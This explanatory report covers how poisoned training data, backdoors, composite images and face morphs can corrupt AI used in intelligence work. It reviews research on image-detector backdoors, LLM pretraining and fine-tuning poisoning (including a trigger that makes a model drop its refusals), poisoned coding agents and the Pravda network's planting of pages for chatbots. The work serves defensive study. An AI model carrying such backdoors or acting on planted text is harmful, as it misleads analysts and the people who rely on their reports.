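# Data poisoning and image morphing as attacks on AI systems used in intelligence work

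## How intelligence agencies use AI and where false data enters

Data poisoning means corrupting the data an AI system learns from so that the system behaves as the attacker wants. Image morphing means blending two or more pictures into one that looks genuine. Both matter to intelligence agencies, which use AI to find objects in satellite photographs, compare faces and sort through text. The agencies' opponents have good reason to feed those systems false material.

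In the technical literature, "image morphing" means blending the faces of two or more people into a single portrait, called a face morph, that may pass as a photograph of each of them. People also use the phrase more loosely for a composite image, which is a scene pieced together from real pictures or altered with generative AI, such as a satellite view with aircraft added to an empty runway. This report covers both because both present an agency with a false picture that it has to decide whether to believe.

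### Three uses of AI in intelligence work

The best-known use is finding objects in satellite and aerial images. In the United States this work belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from such imagery and from maps, known as geospatial intelligence. Its main AI programme is Maven. The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects in surveillance footage, and NGA took over the geospatial part in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The original motive was analyst fatigue. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a demonstration that people who watch screens for sixteen hours a day "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things", as reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The volume of data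 is now at least as strong a motive. NGA's director expects the data coming into the agency to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, according to Bredenkamp's testimony to Congress, *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture* (2026).

NGA Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025 and, according to the agency's deputy director, more than 30,000 by March 2026. Markham (2026), in *National Security Space Programs*, also reported that the programme produces millions of detections and that the time military commands needed to find an object had fallen by as much as 80 percent in some cases. The 80 percent figure is a best case and measures speed, not how often the detections are right.

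Palantir supplies a second product with almost the same name, the Maven Smart System, which merges object detections with drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data on one screen (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). A Pentagon official said it had more than 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (quoted in Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The two products' user counts are separate, so they can't be added together or read as one trend. In a March 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon ordered NGA to hand administration and oversight of the Palantir system to the Pentagon's own AI office (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*).

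The second use is face matching. Software converts each photograph of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar faces, and then measures how close two lists are. A passport gate makes a one-to-one comparison between the traveller's face and the photo in the document. A watchlist search is one-to-many, comparing a single face from a camera or a visa application with every face on file.

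The third use is processing text. A language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, can search a large store of reports and summarise what it finds. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that NGA, which he then directed, was starting to train the best commercial models on its own reporting. He also described a tool that tracks the condition of ports by collecting text from notices, maritime periodicals and port websites. Outsiders write much of that material, so it is an obvious place for false data to enter. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that the Pentagon-wide generative AI platform GenAI.mil had more than two million users in a single week. Most of them presumably do not work in intelligence.

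### How a detector learns and decides

A model that recognizes warships in satellite images learns from examples rather than written rules. Engineers collect a large number of pictures, called the training data, and people label each ship with a box around it and a word or code for its type. During training, the model predicts what is in a picture, and a program compares the prediction with the label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to bring the next prediction closer. After many rounds, the weights hold everything the model has learned, but no one can read them as rules, so an engineer cannot simply open the file and look for an instruction to ignore a certain ship.

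Running the finished model on a new picture is called inference. The model's weights normally no longer change at this stage. The model gives each object it detects a score, and a decision threshold turns that score into an action. Suppose a detector gives an object a score of 0.72 for "missile launcher". An analyst gets an alert if the threshold is 0.70, but not if it is 0.80. A lower threshold catches more real launchers but also flags more lorries and sheds. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA gets millions of detections a day. If even one in a hundred were wrong, analysts would face tens of thousands of false detections daily. Face matching also uses a threshold, and a face morph succeeds when it resembles two people closely enough to meet the threshold for both.

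Labelling takes a great deal of human work, which NGA buys in bulk. When it invited bids for its Sequoia contract, NGA (2024) said the work would cover labelling for object detection, tracking and classification in Maven, and also for language processing. The agency awarded the contract on 25 September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, with a ceiling of $708.3 million, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. NGA may spend up to that amount over a period of up to seven years, but actual spending could be far lower. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* lists BAE Systems, the satellite imagery company Vantor and Whiteboard Federal among the company's partners, so the labelling process involves several firms.

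Labels also contain accidental errors. Enabled Intelligence's annotators deliver about 95 percent data accuracy, according to a promotional release carried in Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026). The release does not define the measure. If it means that one label in twenty is wrong, a set of a million labels contains 50,000 errors before any attack. These errors matter for security because a few hundred deliberately wrong labels would be hard to distinguish from them.

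### One image from sensor to report

An intelligence agency might use a satellite picture of a naval harbour to help train a ship detector, then use the detector to find ships in a later picture of the same harbour. Someone could interfere at every stage of this process.

1. The satellite photographs the harbour. Whoever controls the harbour decides what is there to photograph, and can put out decoys or cover the ships. This needs no access to any computer.

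2. The file travels to the ground and into an archive, together with a record of when, where and by which sensor it was taken. Some of NGA's imagery comes from commercial operators, so it passes through systems that the government does not run. An intruder in any of them could alter the picture, change the record, or insert an image that no satellite ever took. Entry points are numerous in the wider system too: in 2024 an official told Breaking Defense (2024) that the Maven Smart System drew on 179 live data feeds, and software takes in some sensor data with no human step.

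3. A labeller boxes each vessel and names its type. A dishonest labeller, or someone who has broken into the labelling software, can give a ship the wrong type or leave it unmarked.

4. Engineers put the picture into a training set with many others and train the detector. They often begin with a model that somebody else has already partly trained. Poisoned pictures can do their damage here, and so can a corrupted starting model or a change to the training program.

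5. The finished weights go out to users as a file, and an attacker who can replace the file does not need to poison anything. Field training adds another opening. Whitworth described an NGA system that lets military units build new models near the front in hours or days instead of months, which is useful to them and leaves less time for checks.

6. The later picture arrives and the detector runs on it. An attacker can alter this new picture, or can quietly raise the threshold so that a correct detection never reaches anyone.

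7. An analyst looks at the detection, weighs it against other sources and writes a report. The analyst is a safeguard and also a target, because a good enough false picture will persuade a person as well. Maven's detections also feed several other platforms, according to NGA, so an error can spread before the report is finished.

An outsider can reach the first two stages more easily than the others, through the scene itself or through a commercial or public source, so most attempts would probably start there. Stages three to five mostly involve contractors and networks that an outsider would have to penetrate or recruit from.

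A single AI detection can lead directly to an attack. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The account doesn't involve tampering, but an adversary who could add or remove a detection could influence the same kind of decision.

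### Poisoning, evasion and false evidence

The word "attack" covers three different things here, and they call for different defences.

Poisoning changes the model. If someone relabels missile launchers as lorries in part of a training set, the trained detector may misclassify launchers as lorries in genuine photographs for as long as the agency uses those weights. A subtler version gives the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is in the picture.

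An evasion attack changes a model's input but not the model itself. The owner of a vehicle might cover it with a pattern that an image-recognition model misreads. *Hiring a Hackable Colleague* (Lievisse Adriaanse, 2024), a master's thesis on attacks against automated intelligence work, reviews such patches and textures aimed at the image recognition in drones. The detector finds the vehicle again once the pattern is removed, whereas a detector that has learned from poisoned data to ignore the vehicle will still miss it.

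A false image can lead to a false report even when the AI system makes no error. If a composite image shows four bombers on an airfield that was empty, a detector that works properly will report four bombers, and an analyst who checks its work will also count four. Similarly, a face morph in a passport may resemble the traveller closely enough for both the matching software and the border officer to accept it. Retraining the detector on cleaner data would not prevent the false bomber count, so it is more useful to check where the image came from.

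In practice the three can overlap. NGA says it wants to get better at converting what it calls structured observations, the records in which analysts log what they have seen, into training labels. This is sensible because it reuses expert work that the agency has already paid for, but it can also carry a forgery into the training data. If an analyst accepts the composite and logs four bombers, that observation can become a label, and the next detector can train on an aircraft that never existed. One such picture among many thousands would probably have little effect on the detector, but a steady supply with the same invented feature might have a large one. The forger would not need access to the training system. The forgery can also enter training data as text, because a report that relies on the image joins the body of reporting on which NGA has begun to train language models.

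In 2024 NGA's Whitworth warned of "very clever adversaries out there that will confound some of the training data", in remarks published in GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. He trusted analysts with ten to forty years' experience to notice quickly when a model went wrong and to see that it was recalibrated. Relying on analysts is reasonable when a model begins to mislabel common objects. It works less well against a backdoor, because analysts have nothing odd to notice until the cue appears, and even less well against a composite that an experienced analyst has already accepted.

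At NGA's regional processing hubs, automated tools already do about 30 percent of basic analytic work, according to Markham, and the agency adopted detectors because people could not look at everything. A veteran analyst can reject a false detection in the queue, but a ship that the detector has learned to miss never appears there, so someone would find it only by going back to the original image for another reason.

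## How poisoned training data changes an image-recognition model

Poisoning attacks differ mainly in how much of a model's behaviour they change. The usual classification, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), separates attacks that lower accuracy on all inputs from attacks that change the answer for a few chosen inputs, and treats backdoors as a further type. An ordinary accuracy test is less likely to reveal an attack that changes less of the model's behaviour.

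### Wrong labels, chosen targets and clean labels

The crudest method is to mislabel training pictures at random, so that some ships are labeled as piers and some piers as ships. This is inefficient because if an attacker mislabels one ship in ten, the model still trains on nine correct examples for every wrong one and mostly learns the right answer. According to NIST, such an attack may require a large percentage of poisoned examples, and engineers can usually detect it because the damage shows up in standard performance measures. A detector whose accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80 would probably never go into service. The delay to the agency could help an opponent in a crisis, but the opponent would have no control over what the detector misses.

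Targeted poisoning concentrates wrong labels on one kind of object. Suppose a training set contains 100,000 labelled vehicles, including 500 missile launchers of one type, and a dishonest labeller marks 400 of those launchers as lorries. Only 0.4 percent of all the labels are wrong, but this launcher has four wrong labels for every right one, so the model will probably learn to classify it as a lorry. If the launcher is equally rare in the test pictures, missing every one lowers overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. An engineer who checked accuracy for each vehicle type would notice the problem, unless the same labeller had also worked on the test pictures and the test therefore counted the wrong answers as correct.

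A backdoor is more selective, because the model recognises the launcher correctly except when a trigger is in the picture. Research on backdoors began with BadNets, a 2017 project in which Gu and colleagues stamped a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. Their traffic-sign model read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. Researchers judge a backdoor by the model's accuracy on normal images and by the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the BadNets success rates as near-perfect, with normal accuracy essentially unchanged.

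An inspector who opens the right file can still catch any of these attacks, because a picture of a launcher marked "lorry" is visibly wrong. Clean-label poisoning removes that chance because the attacker alters the pictures and leaves the labels correct. It suits an opponent who can supply pictures but cannot influence the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware analysis, where anyone, including an attacker, can submit a file and somebody else labels it. An agency that trains on commercial or public imagery is in a similar position.

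Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, tested the idea on face recognition with photographs of ten volunteers. In their example, an employee wants the system to identify him as the chief executive whenever he wears a particular pair of sunglasses. The attacker slightly changes the pixels in some of the chief executive's photographs, which still show the chief executive without sunglasses and are correctly labelled. The changes move each photograph's embedding towards that of the employee in sunglasses, so the model learns to associate the employee in sunglasses with the chief executive.

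Dao and colleagues reached attack success rates of 85 to 100 percent with the best method and the looser of two limits on how far the pixels could change. They altered 5 or 10 percent of the target person's photographs, and accuracy on normal photographs stayed above 99 percent. The same method did much worse on animals, making the model mistake a cat for another animal in only about 5 to 36 percent of cases when the trigger was a tennis ball. The researchers attribute the difference to sunglasses hiding the eyes, which matter a great deal for recognising a face, whereas a tennis ball is a small part of a picture of a cat. A mark on a ship's deck seems closer to the tennis ball in this respect. The attacker in these tests also knew which type of model the victim would train, and unintended objects sometimes set off the backdoor.

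For one pair of volunteers, the model mistook the first for the second in 26 percent of the sunglasses photographs, even though the researchers had added no trigger images to the training data. They suspect that the second person's eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses. Such "natural" backdoors can form without an attacker.

### Why a backdoor leaves normal accuracy intact

A very small model is enough to show the principle. Let x stand for the features by which the model recognises a vehicle, such as its outline and shadow, and w for the weights on those features. Let t be 1 if the trigger is in the picture and 0 if it is not, and let v be the weight on t. The model's score for "vehicle" is

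score = w·x + v·t

and a standard formula converts the score into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Before any poisoning, v is 0, so for a vehicle whose features give w·x = 3, the model assigns a 95 percent probability to "vehicle", with or without the trigger.

During training, each picture changes v in proportion to

(label − confidence) × t

where the label is 1 for "vehicle" and 0 for "no vehicle". A clean picture has t = 0, so the product is 0 and v stays where it is, no matter how many clean pictures the engineers use. A poisoned picture shows a vehicle with the trigger and carries the label "no vehicle". At first the product is (0 − 0.95) × 1 = −0.95, and v falls. By the time v reaches −3, the vehicle with the trigger scores 0, the confidence is 50 percent and the push has shrunk to −0.5. At v = −6 the score is −3 and the confidence is 5 percent, so there is little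 error left to correct. The same vehicle without the trigger still scores 3, because −6 × 0 is 0.

The poisoned pictures also change w, because they show ordinary vehicle features under the label "no vehicle". Thousands of clean vehicle pictures counteract that change, but no clean picture counteracts the change to v, so the model fits the false labels almost entirely by changing v. If the agency then tests the model on 10,000 clean pictures, v has no effect on the results because t is 0 in every picture.

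The example also suggests why a small amount of poison can be enough. The final value of v depends only on the labels of the pictures that contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger also appears in pictures of correctly labelled vehicles. With one of these for every poisoned picture, training settles at 50 percent confidence, which means v = −3. With nine, it settles at 90 percent and v reaches only about −0.8. An attacker therefore wants a trigger that is rare in correctly labelled data. A defender could weaken the backdoor by adding correctly labelled pictures that contain the trigger, but would first have to know what it was.

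A real network has to recognise the trigger from pixels, as it recognises everything else, because no separate input indicates whether the trigger is present. It can miss a trigger seen from an unusual angle or mistake something similar for it. Most of the doubt about whether these attacks would work in practice comes from these possible errors.

### Backdoors in object detectors

The models described so far give one answer for a whole picture. Imagery analysis mostly uses object detectors, which output a set of labelled boxes, so an attacker has more to change.

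IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 and paid research teams to find backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that the programme's test team trained 19,264 models for this purpose and put backdoors in about half. In the early rounds, the team pasted an invented traffic sign onto a street scene, added a coloured polygon as the trigger and changed the label.

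Many of the triggers were conditional, working only on one kind of object, in a certain place on the object or in a certain colour. To tie a trigger to one kind of object, the team also put the polygon on other objects and left their labels correct, so that the model learned to respond to the combination. In the small model above, t would be 1 only when both the trigger and the right object are present. Conditions make accidental discovery less likely, because someone who notices an odd mark and tries it on the wrong object will see the model behave normally. Other triggers were colour changes to the whole image, such as a sepia tint, which were harder to find with methods that searched for a compact patch.

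Reese and colleagues describe four effects that a trigger could have once the programme moved on to object detection. It could delete a box, add a false one, move one, or give one the wrong label. In a later round, described on NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* page, a moved box shifted by its own size in a compass direction and an added box appeared around the trigger. An effect could be local, changing only the object that carried the trigger, or global, changing every object of that kind in the picture. In one of the final report's illustrations, a detector finds every zebra in a herd except the one with the trigger patch. Another shows a moved box in a real photograph, where the trigger sits in a roundabout. Reese and colleagues point out that such a trigger could pass for part of the scene, like a piece of public art.

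Deletion is the most harmful of the four effects for an analyst watching a site for activity, because it leaves no box to check. An added box wastes time, but the analyst can look at the spot and see that nothing is there. A moved box still draws attention to roughly the right area. Mislabelling is closer to deletion, because a launcher marked as a lorry may not set off an alert for launchers, though it still appears in any count of vehicles.

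Analysts also often watch for changes in number. Suppose an airfield normally holds 12 bombers and 8 more arrive. If the new bombers carry a trigger with a local deletion effect, the detector still counts 12, as it would on a normal day. A global effect would be easier to notice, because the count would drop to zero and someone would probably investigate.

### How reliably the attacks work on detectors

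TrojAI's test team controlled the whole training process, so its models prove that such backdoors can exist, but not that an outsider could plant one by slipping pictures or labels into a training set. The team also set aside more than 28,000 further models, some because they weren't accurate enough and others because they were surplus, so the programme's output can't be used as a success rate.

The most careful evidence suggests that poisoning attacks on object detectors are often less successful than earlier researchers claimed. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) repeated earlier attacks on several widely used detectors and measured the result object by object. Some earlier researchers had counted an attack as successful whenever the detector reported the false class, even if it also reported the true one. On a standard set of everyday photographs, an attack meant to mislabel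 objects produced the false class more than 99 percent of the time. But one detector, Faster R-CNN, still reported the true class for 45 percent of those objects, and another, FCOS, for 76 percent. An analyst who saw both "lorry" and "launcher" on the same vehicle would be more likely to examine it closely than to ignore it.

Making objects disappear was harder still. The table gives results for traffic signs, with the trigger either edited into the images or attached to real signs that were then photographed. The "data only" columns show the best result from three attacks that corrupt only the training data: two earlier attacks and the researchers' own variant of one of them. BadDet+ is the researchers' own attack, which also alters the training program to penalise the model for recognising an object that carries the trigger.

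| Detector | Data only, edited images | Data only, real signs | BadDet+, edited images | BadDet+, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 13% | 8% | 95% | 62% |
| FCOS | 62% | 15% | 94% | 60% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 51% | 93% | 66% |
| DINO | 94% | 70% | 98% | 85% |

*Attack success rate for making a sign disappear, averaged over fixed trigger positions, from Dunnett and colleagues.*

Raising the share of poisoned data in the data-only attacks either failed to produce the intended behaviour or badly damaged normal accuracy, which would reveal the attack. The results also depended heavily on the detector, and an outsider may not know which one an agency uses. The same poisoned data might be almost harmless to Faster R-CNN but dangerous to DINO. BadDet+ is much more reliable, but it requires control of training, so the likely attacker is a contractor, an intruder in a cloud service or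 the supplier of a partly trained model.

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) reported a more worrying result in *CIS-BA*. Their attacker altered only the labels and had no control over training, like a contractor hired to label an agency's images. The trigger was an arrangement of two ordinary things, a person and an umbrella held overhead, and the backdoor made the detector either miss the person or report a stop sign. The researchers changed labels in 1,779 of 118,287 training images, or 1.5 percent. They then filmed nine videos of real people with umbrellas, varying the light, distance and angle.

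The attack's average success rate was about 99 percent or higher in the six videos with a steady arrangement and between 95 and 98 percent in the three where it kept changing. Normal accuracy fell by at most 0.9 percentage points. Success levelled off once the poisoned share of the training data passed about 0.9 percent, well below the error rate that some labelling contractors accept in ordinary work. The backdoor also triggered by mistake, on average in 0.5 to 3.9 percent of the frames where the arrangement did not meet the attacker's conditions. In one video the figure reached 11 percent.

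These results are strong, but the test was narrow. The nine videos contain 17,100 frames, which at 60 frames a second is less than five minutes of film, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. Zhao and colleagues tested only two versions of YOLO, and Dunnett and colleagues also found that poisoned data alone could work well for mislabelling on YOLO models. The two studies still disagree about disappearance on YOLO, likely because they used different kinds of trigger. A patch pasted into training pictures can look quite different on a real sign, whereas the umbrellas were already in the training photographs and looked similar in the videos. If that is right, the BadDet+ results for data-only attacks apply more to pasted patches than to poisoning in general. An inspector would also have trouble spotting a trigger made of two common objects in a common position.

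A third study shows how much the position of a patch can matter. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on a simple patch in one corner of the image. The attack succeeded about 94 percent of the time with the patch in that corner, but only about 20 percent of the time on average when they moved it around the picture. Training instead on photographs of a mug from many angles, at many sizes and positions, raised the average to about 91 percent. In the mug attack, the attacker controlled training and poisoned 30 to 70 percent of the data. The researchers call the attack practical, but they inserted the mug into the test images digitally, so the result is weak evidence of how the attack would perform with a real mug in front of a camera.

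Together, the studies suggest that an insider or a compromised supplier is a serious threat to an object detector. There is much weaker evidence of a threat from an outsider who can only contribute pictures. The threat from a dishonest labeller falls somewhere in between, and the umbrella experiment is a good reason not to dismiss it.

### Tests on overhead and radar imagery

The studies of how reliably these attacks work used everyday photographs, traffic signs and ordinary video, not satellite or aerial imagery. Few tests have used overhead imagery, and in most of those the model classified whole images, which is easier than finding objects in them.

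*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes the first experiments on satellite images, which followed the BadNets pattern. The researchers added a trigger to some pictures of land use and gave those pictures false labels. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) then introduced a trigger that people cannot see. An invisible trigger helps an attacker who can edit the image file, but it is little use to someone who controls only what is on the ground, because a satellite has to be able to photograph the trigger.

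Radar satellites matter to intelligence agencies because they see through cloud and at night. Research on attacking radar recognition has concentrated on evasion, which leaves the model unchanged. In *SAIPAS* (2025), for example, simulated metal reflectors beside a target fooled recognition models 69 percent of the time on average, compared with 7 percent for randomly arranged reflectors. Research on backdoors is more recent, and the field is still small. In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor on radar images of ships and military vehicles and wrote that no one had previously studied backdoors in such models. That claim was slightly overstated by the time the journal published it in July, because *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) had proposed a defence in January. It covers radar models that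 several sites train together, where an attacker might corrupt one site's data by feeding false signals to its sensor.

TrojAI produced the closest match to an intelligence agency's detectors. For its February 2023 round, the test team trained detectors on synthetic street scenes and on DOTA, a public collection of aerial photographs. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* record lists 128 models in the published training set, half of them poisoned. The team wanted to know whether methods for finding backdoors would carry over from one kind of image to another. It did not test whether an outsider could have planted the backdoors, or whether a trigger placed on the ground would work in aerial photographs.

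An overhead view would help the attacker predict the trigger's size in the picture, because a satellite photographs the ground from a fairly constant distance, whereas a street camera photographs the same object from near and far. But the trigger also has to cover enough pixels. When Liu and colleagues trained a detector on a patch 50 pixels wide and then shrank the patch to 10 pixels, attack success fell from 76 percent to about 20 percent with one method of inserting it, and from 87 percent to under 10 percent with another. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a 50-pixel patch is 15 metres wide, longer than most lorries. An attacker could train on a smaller trigger, but a mark that shows up reliably in satellite images would probably still have to be something like a painted roof, a row of parked vehicles or the middle of a roundabout.

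## How planted text changes what a language model says

A trigger in text is more dependable than one painted on a roof, because a phrase has the same characters wherever it appears, while a painted mark looks different in photographs taken from different angles or in different light. Text is also easier to plant, since developers train language models on huge collections of web pages and almost anyone can publish one.

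Planted text can reach a model's answers by two routes. If it gets into the training data, it changes the model's weights, as poisoned pictures do. If a model searches the web or a database while answering a question, it can find the planted text and repeat it without any change to its weights. Laboratory results are more alarming for the training route, but the search route is easier to use, and there is much more evidence about it from chatbots in everyday use.

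### How many poisoned documents it takes

Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large amount of text. Developers call this stage pretraining. A common rule is to use about 20 tokens for every parameter, or weight, in the model, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 percent. For this model, the attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, and a larger model would require more.

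Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that this assumption was wrong for the backdoors they tested. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

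Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and then switched, after the trigger, to random gibberish. The aim was a model that wrote normally until it met the trigger and then produced gibberish too. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that a model gives to each token in a text. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than normal prose, because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

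With 250 documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so they were a tiny part of the largest training set:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

For the smallest model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not protect it. As with image models, this is probably because clean examples do little to weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples.

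To test a second behaviour, the researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and again success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model usually continued in English when the prompt contained a similar phrase instead of the real trigger, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would usually see nothing wrong.

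These results are limited evidence about the risk to intelligence work. The researchers tested backdoors that produce gibberish or a sudden change of language, both of which are obvious to a reader, and did not test any that slant an assessment. They chose these behaviors partly because they could measure them without further training. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on that point as inconclusive. They also tested no models above 13 billion parameters, and the commercial models that agencies adapt are probably much larger. The trend across sizes makes it unwise to assume that a larger model would be safe, but it is not known whether 250 poisoned documents would be enough to backdoor one.

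### Poison in the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. It matters to agencies because they can do it themselves, as NGA does with its own reporting.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned only on clean data. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. An agency therefore can't count on a large archive of honest reports to dilute a small number of planted ones.

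After the attack, the researchers gave the models that switched to German at least 1,700 more steps of training on only clean text, and the attack success rate slowly fell from nearly 100 percent. How fast it fell depended on how they had originally mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger by the end. With only three cases to compare, the researchers did not try to explain the difference. Nobody yet knows how much clean training would be enough for an agency to rely on.

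Poisoning can do more harm when a model can act, as a coding agent does. A coding agent is a language model that writes programs and runs commands on a computer. Souly and colleagues left the question of backdoors in agents to later work. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) described how poisoned datasets and poisoned model files could make coding agents run an attacker's code. The attack takes place after pretraining, when many organisations download data or a partly trained model from others. An agency that builds a coding agent from outside data or models has to worry about what the agent might do on the network as well as what it might write.

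### Planting a preference

An adversary would often rather have a model slightly biased towards a false conclusion than one that breaks down. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted text can cause such a bias. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed them into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then gave each model pairs of sentences identical except for the swapped names, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version. An unbiased model would do so about 50 percent of the time.

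The table shows their results for the largest model, before and after fine-tuning on clean examples of helpful and safe conversation.

| Poisoned share of training tokens | Raw model | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

*How often a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice, from Graf and colleagues.*

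The planted preference was clear in the raw model, but most of it disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning. Larger models lost more of it than smaller ones. When the researchers used the highest dose and removed the question-and-answer labels to make the planted text look more natural, the largest model kept no preference after fine-tuning. These results are reassuring, though the models were very small by current standards.

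The number of planted tokens seems to matter more than their share of the training data here too. Graf and colleagues trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.01 percent of the data for the 65-million-parameter model is about 260,000 tokens, and 0.001 percent for the 709-million-parameter model is about 284,000. Those amounts moved the raw models' preferences by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, respectively, although the larger model had trained on about eleven times as much text.

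Unlike a backdoor, a planted preference has no trigger, so it has to compete with all the other training text about the subject, and anyone who asks the right question can observe it. The web has a great deal of honest text about Boeing and Airbus but very little about a minor naval base, so a planted claim about the base might face less competition. Neither study tested such an obscure subject.

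### Planted pages that a model reads when it answers

A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training, so developers often connect it to a search system. When a user asks a question, the system looks for relevant passages on the web or in a database and adds them to the question. The model then writes an answer from the combined text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

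An attacker can exploit a language model that searches for documents before answering by publishing a page that the search is likely to find. Some researchers call this "RAG poisoning", though it doesn't involve tampering with the model's training. The page has to rank high enough in the search for the model to receive it, and the model then has to rely on it. *PoisonedRAG*, a study described in the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), achieved a success rate above 90 percent with only five planted documents for each question. However, the attacker has to anticipate each question and plant separate documents for it.

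### The Pravda network

The best-known real case is a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network, or Portal Kombat, which the French government agency Viginum exposed in February 2024. By early 2025 it had about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries and had published 3.6 million articles in one year, according to an audit by the ratings company NewsGuard that the AI Incident Database reproduces. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reported that the sites only republish other material, mostly from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. They have few human readers, and The Decoder found that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the network's real audience was probably chatbots and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

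NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. In March 2025 it reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagreed with both the figure and the explanation. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring method, for using obscure questions, and for including in its figure some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation. They asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

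All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched stories on the Pravda sites, and none appeared in answers about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects that reliable publishers have barely covered. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds the Pravda page because there is little else to find. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites would have turned up across all kinds of questions.

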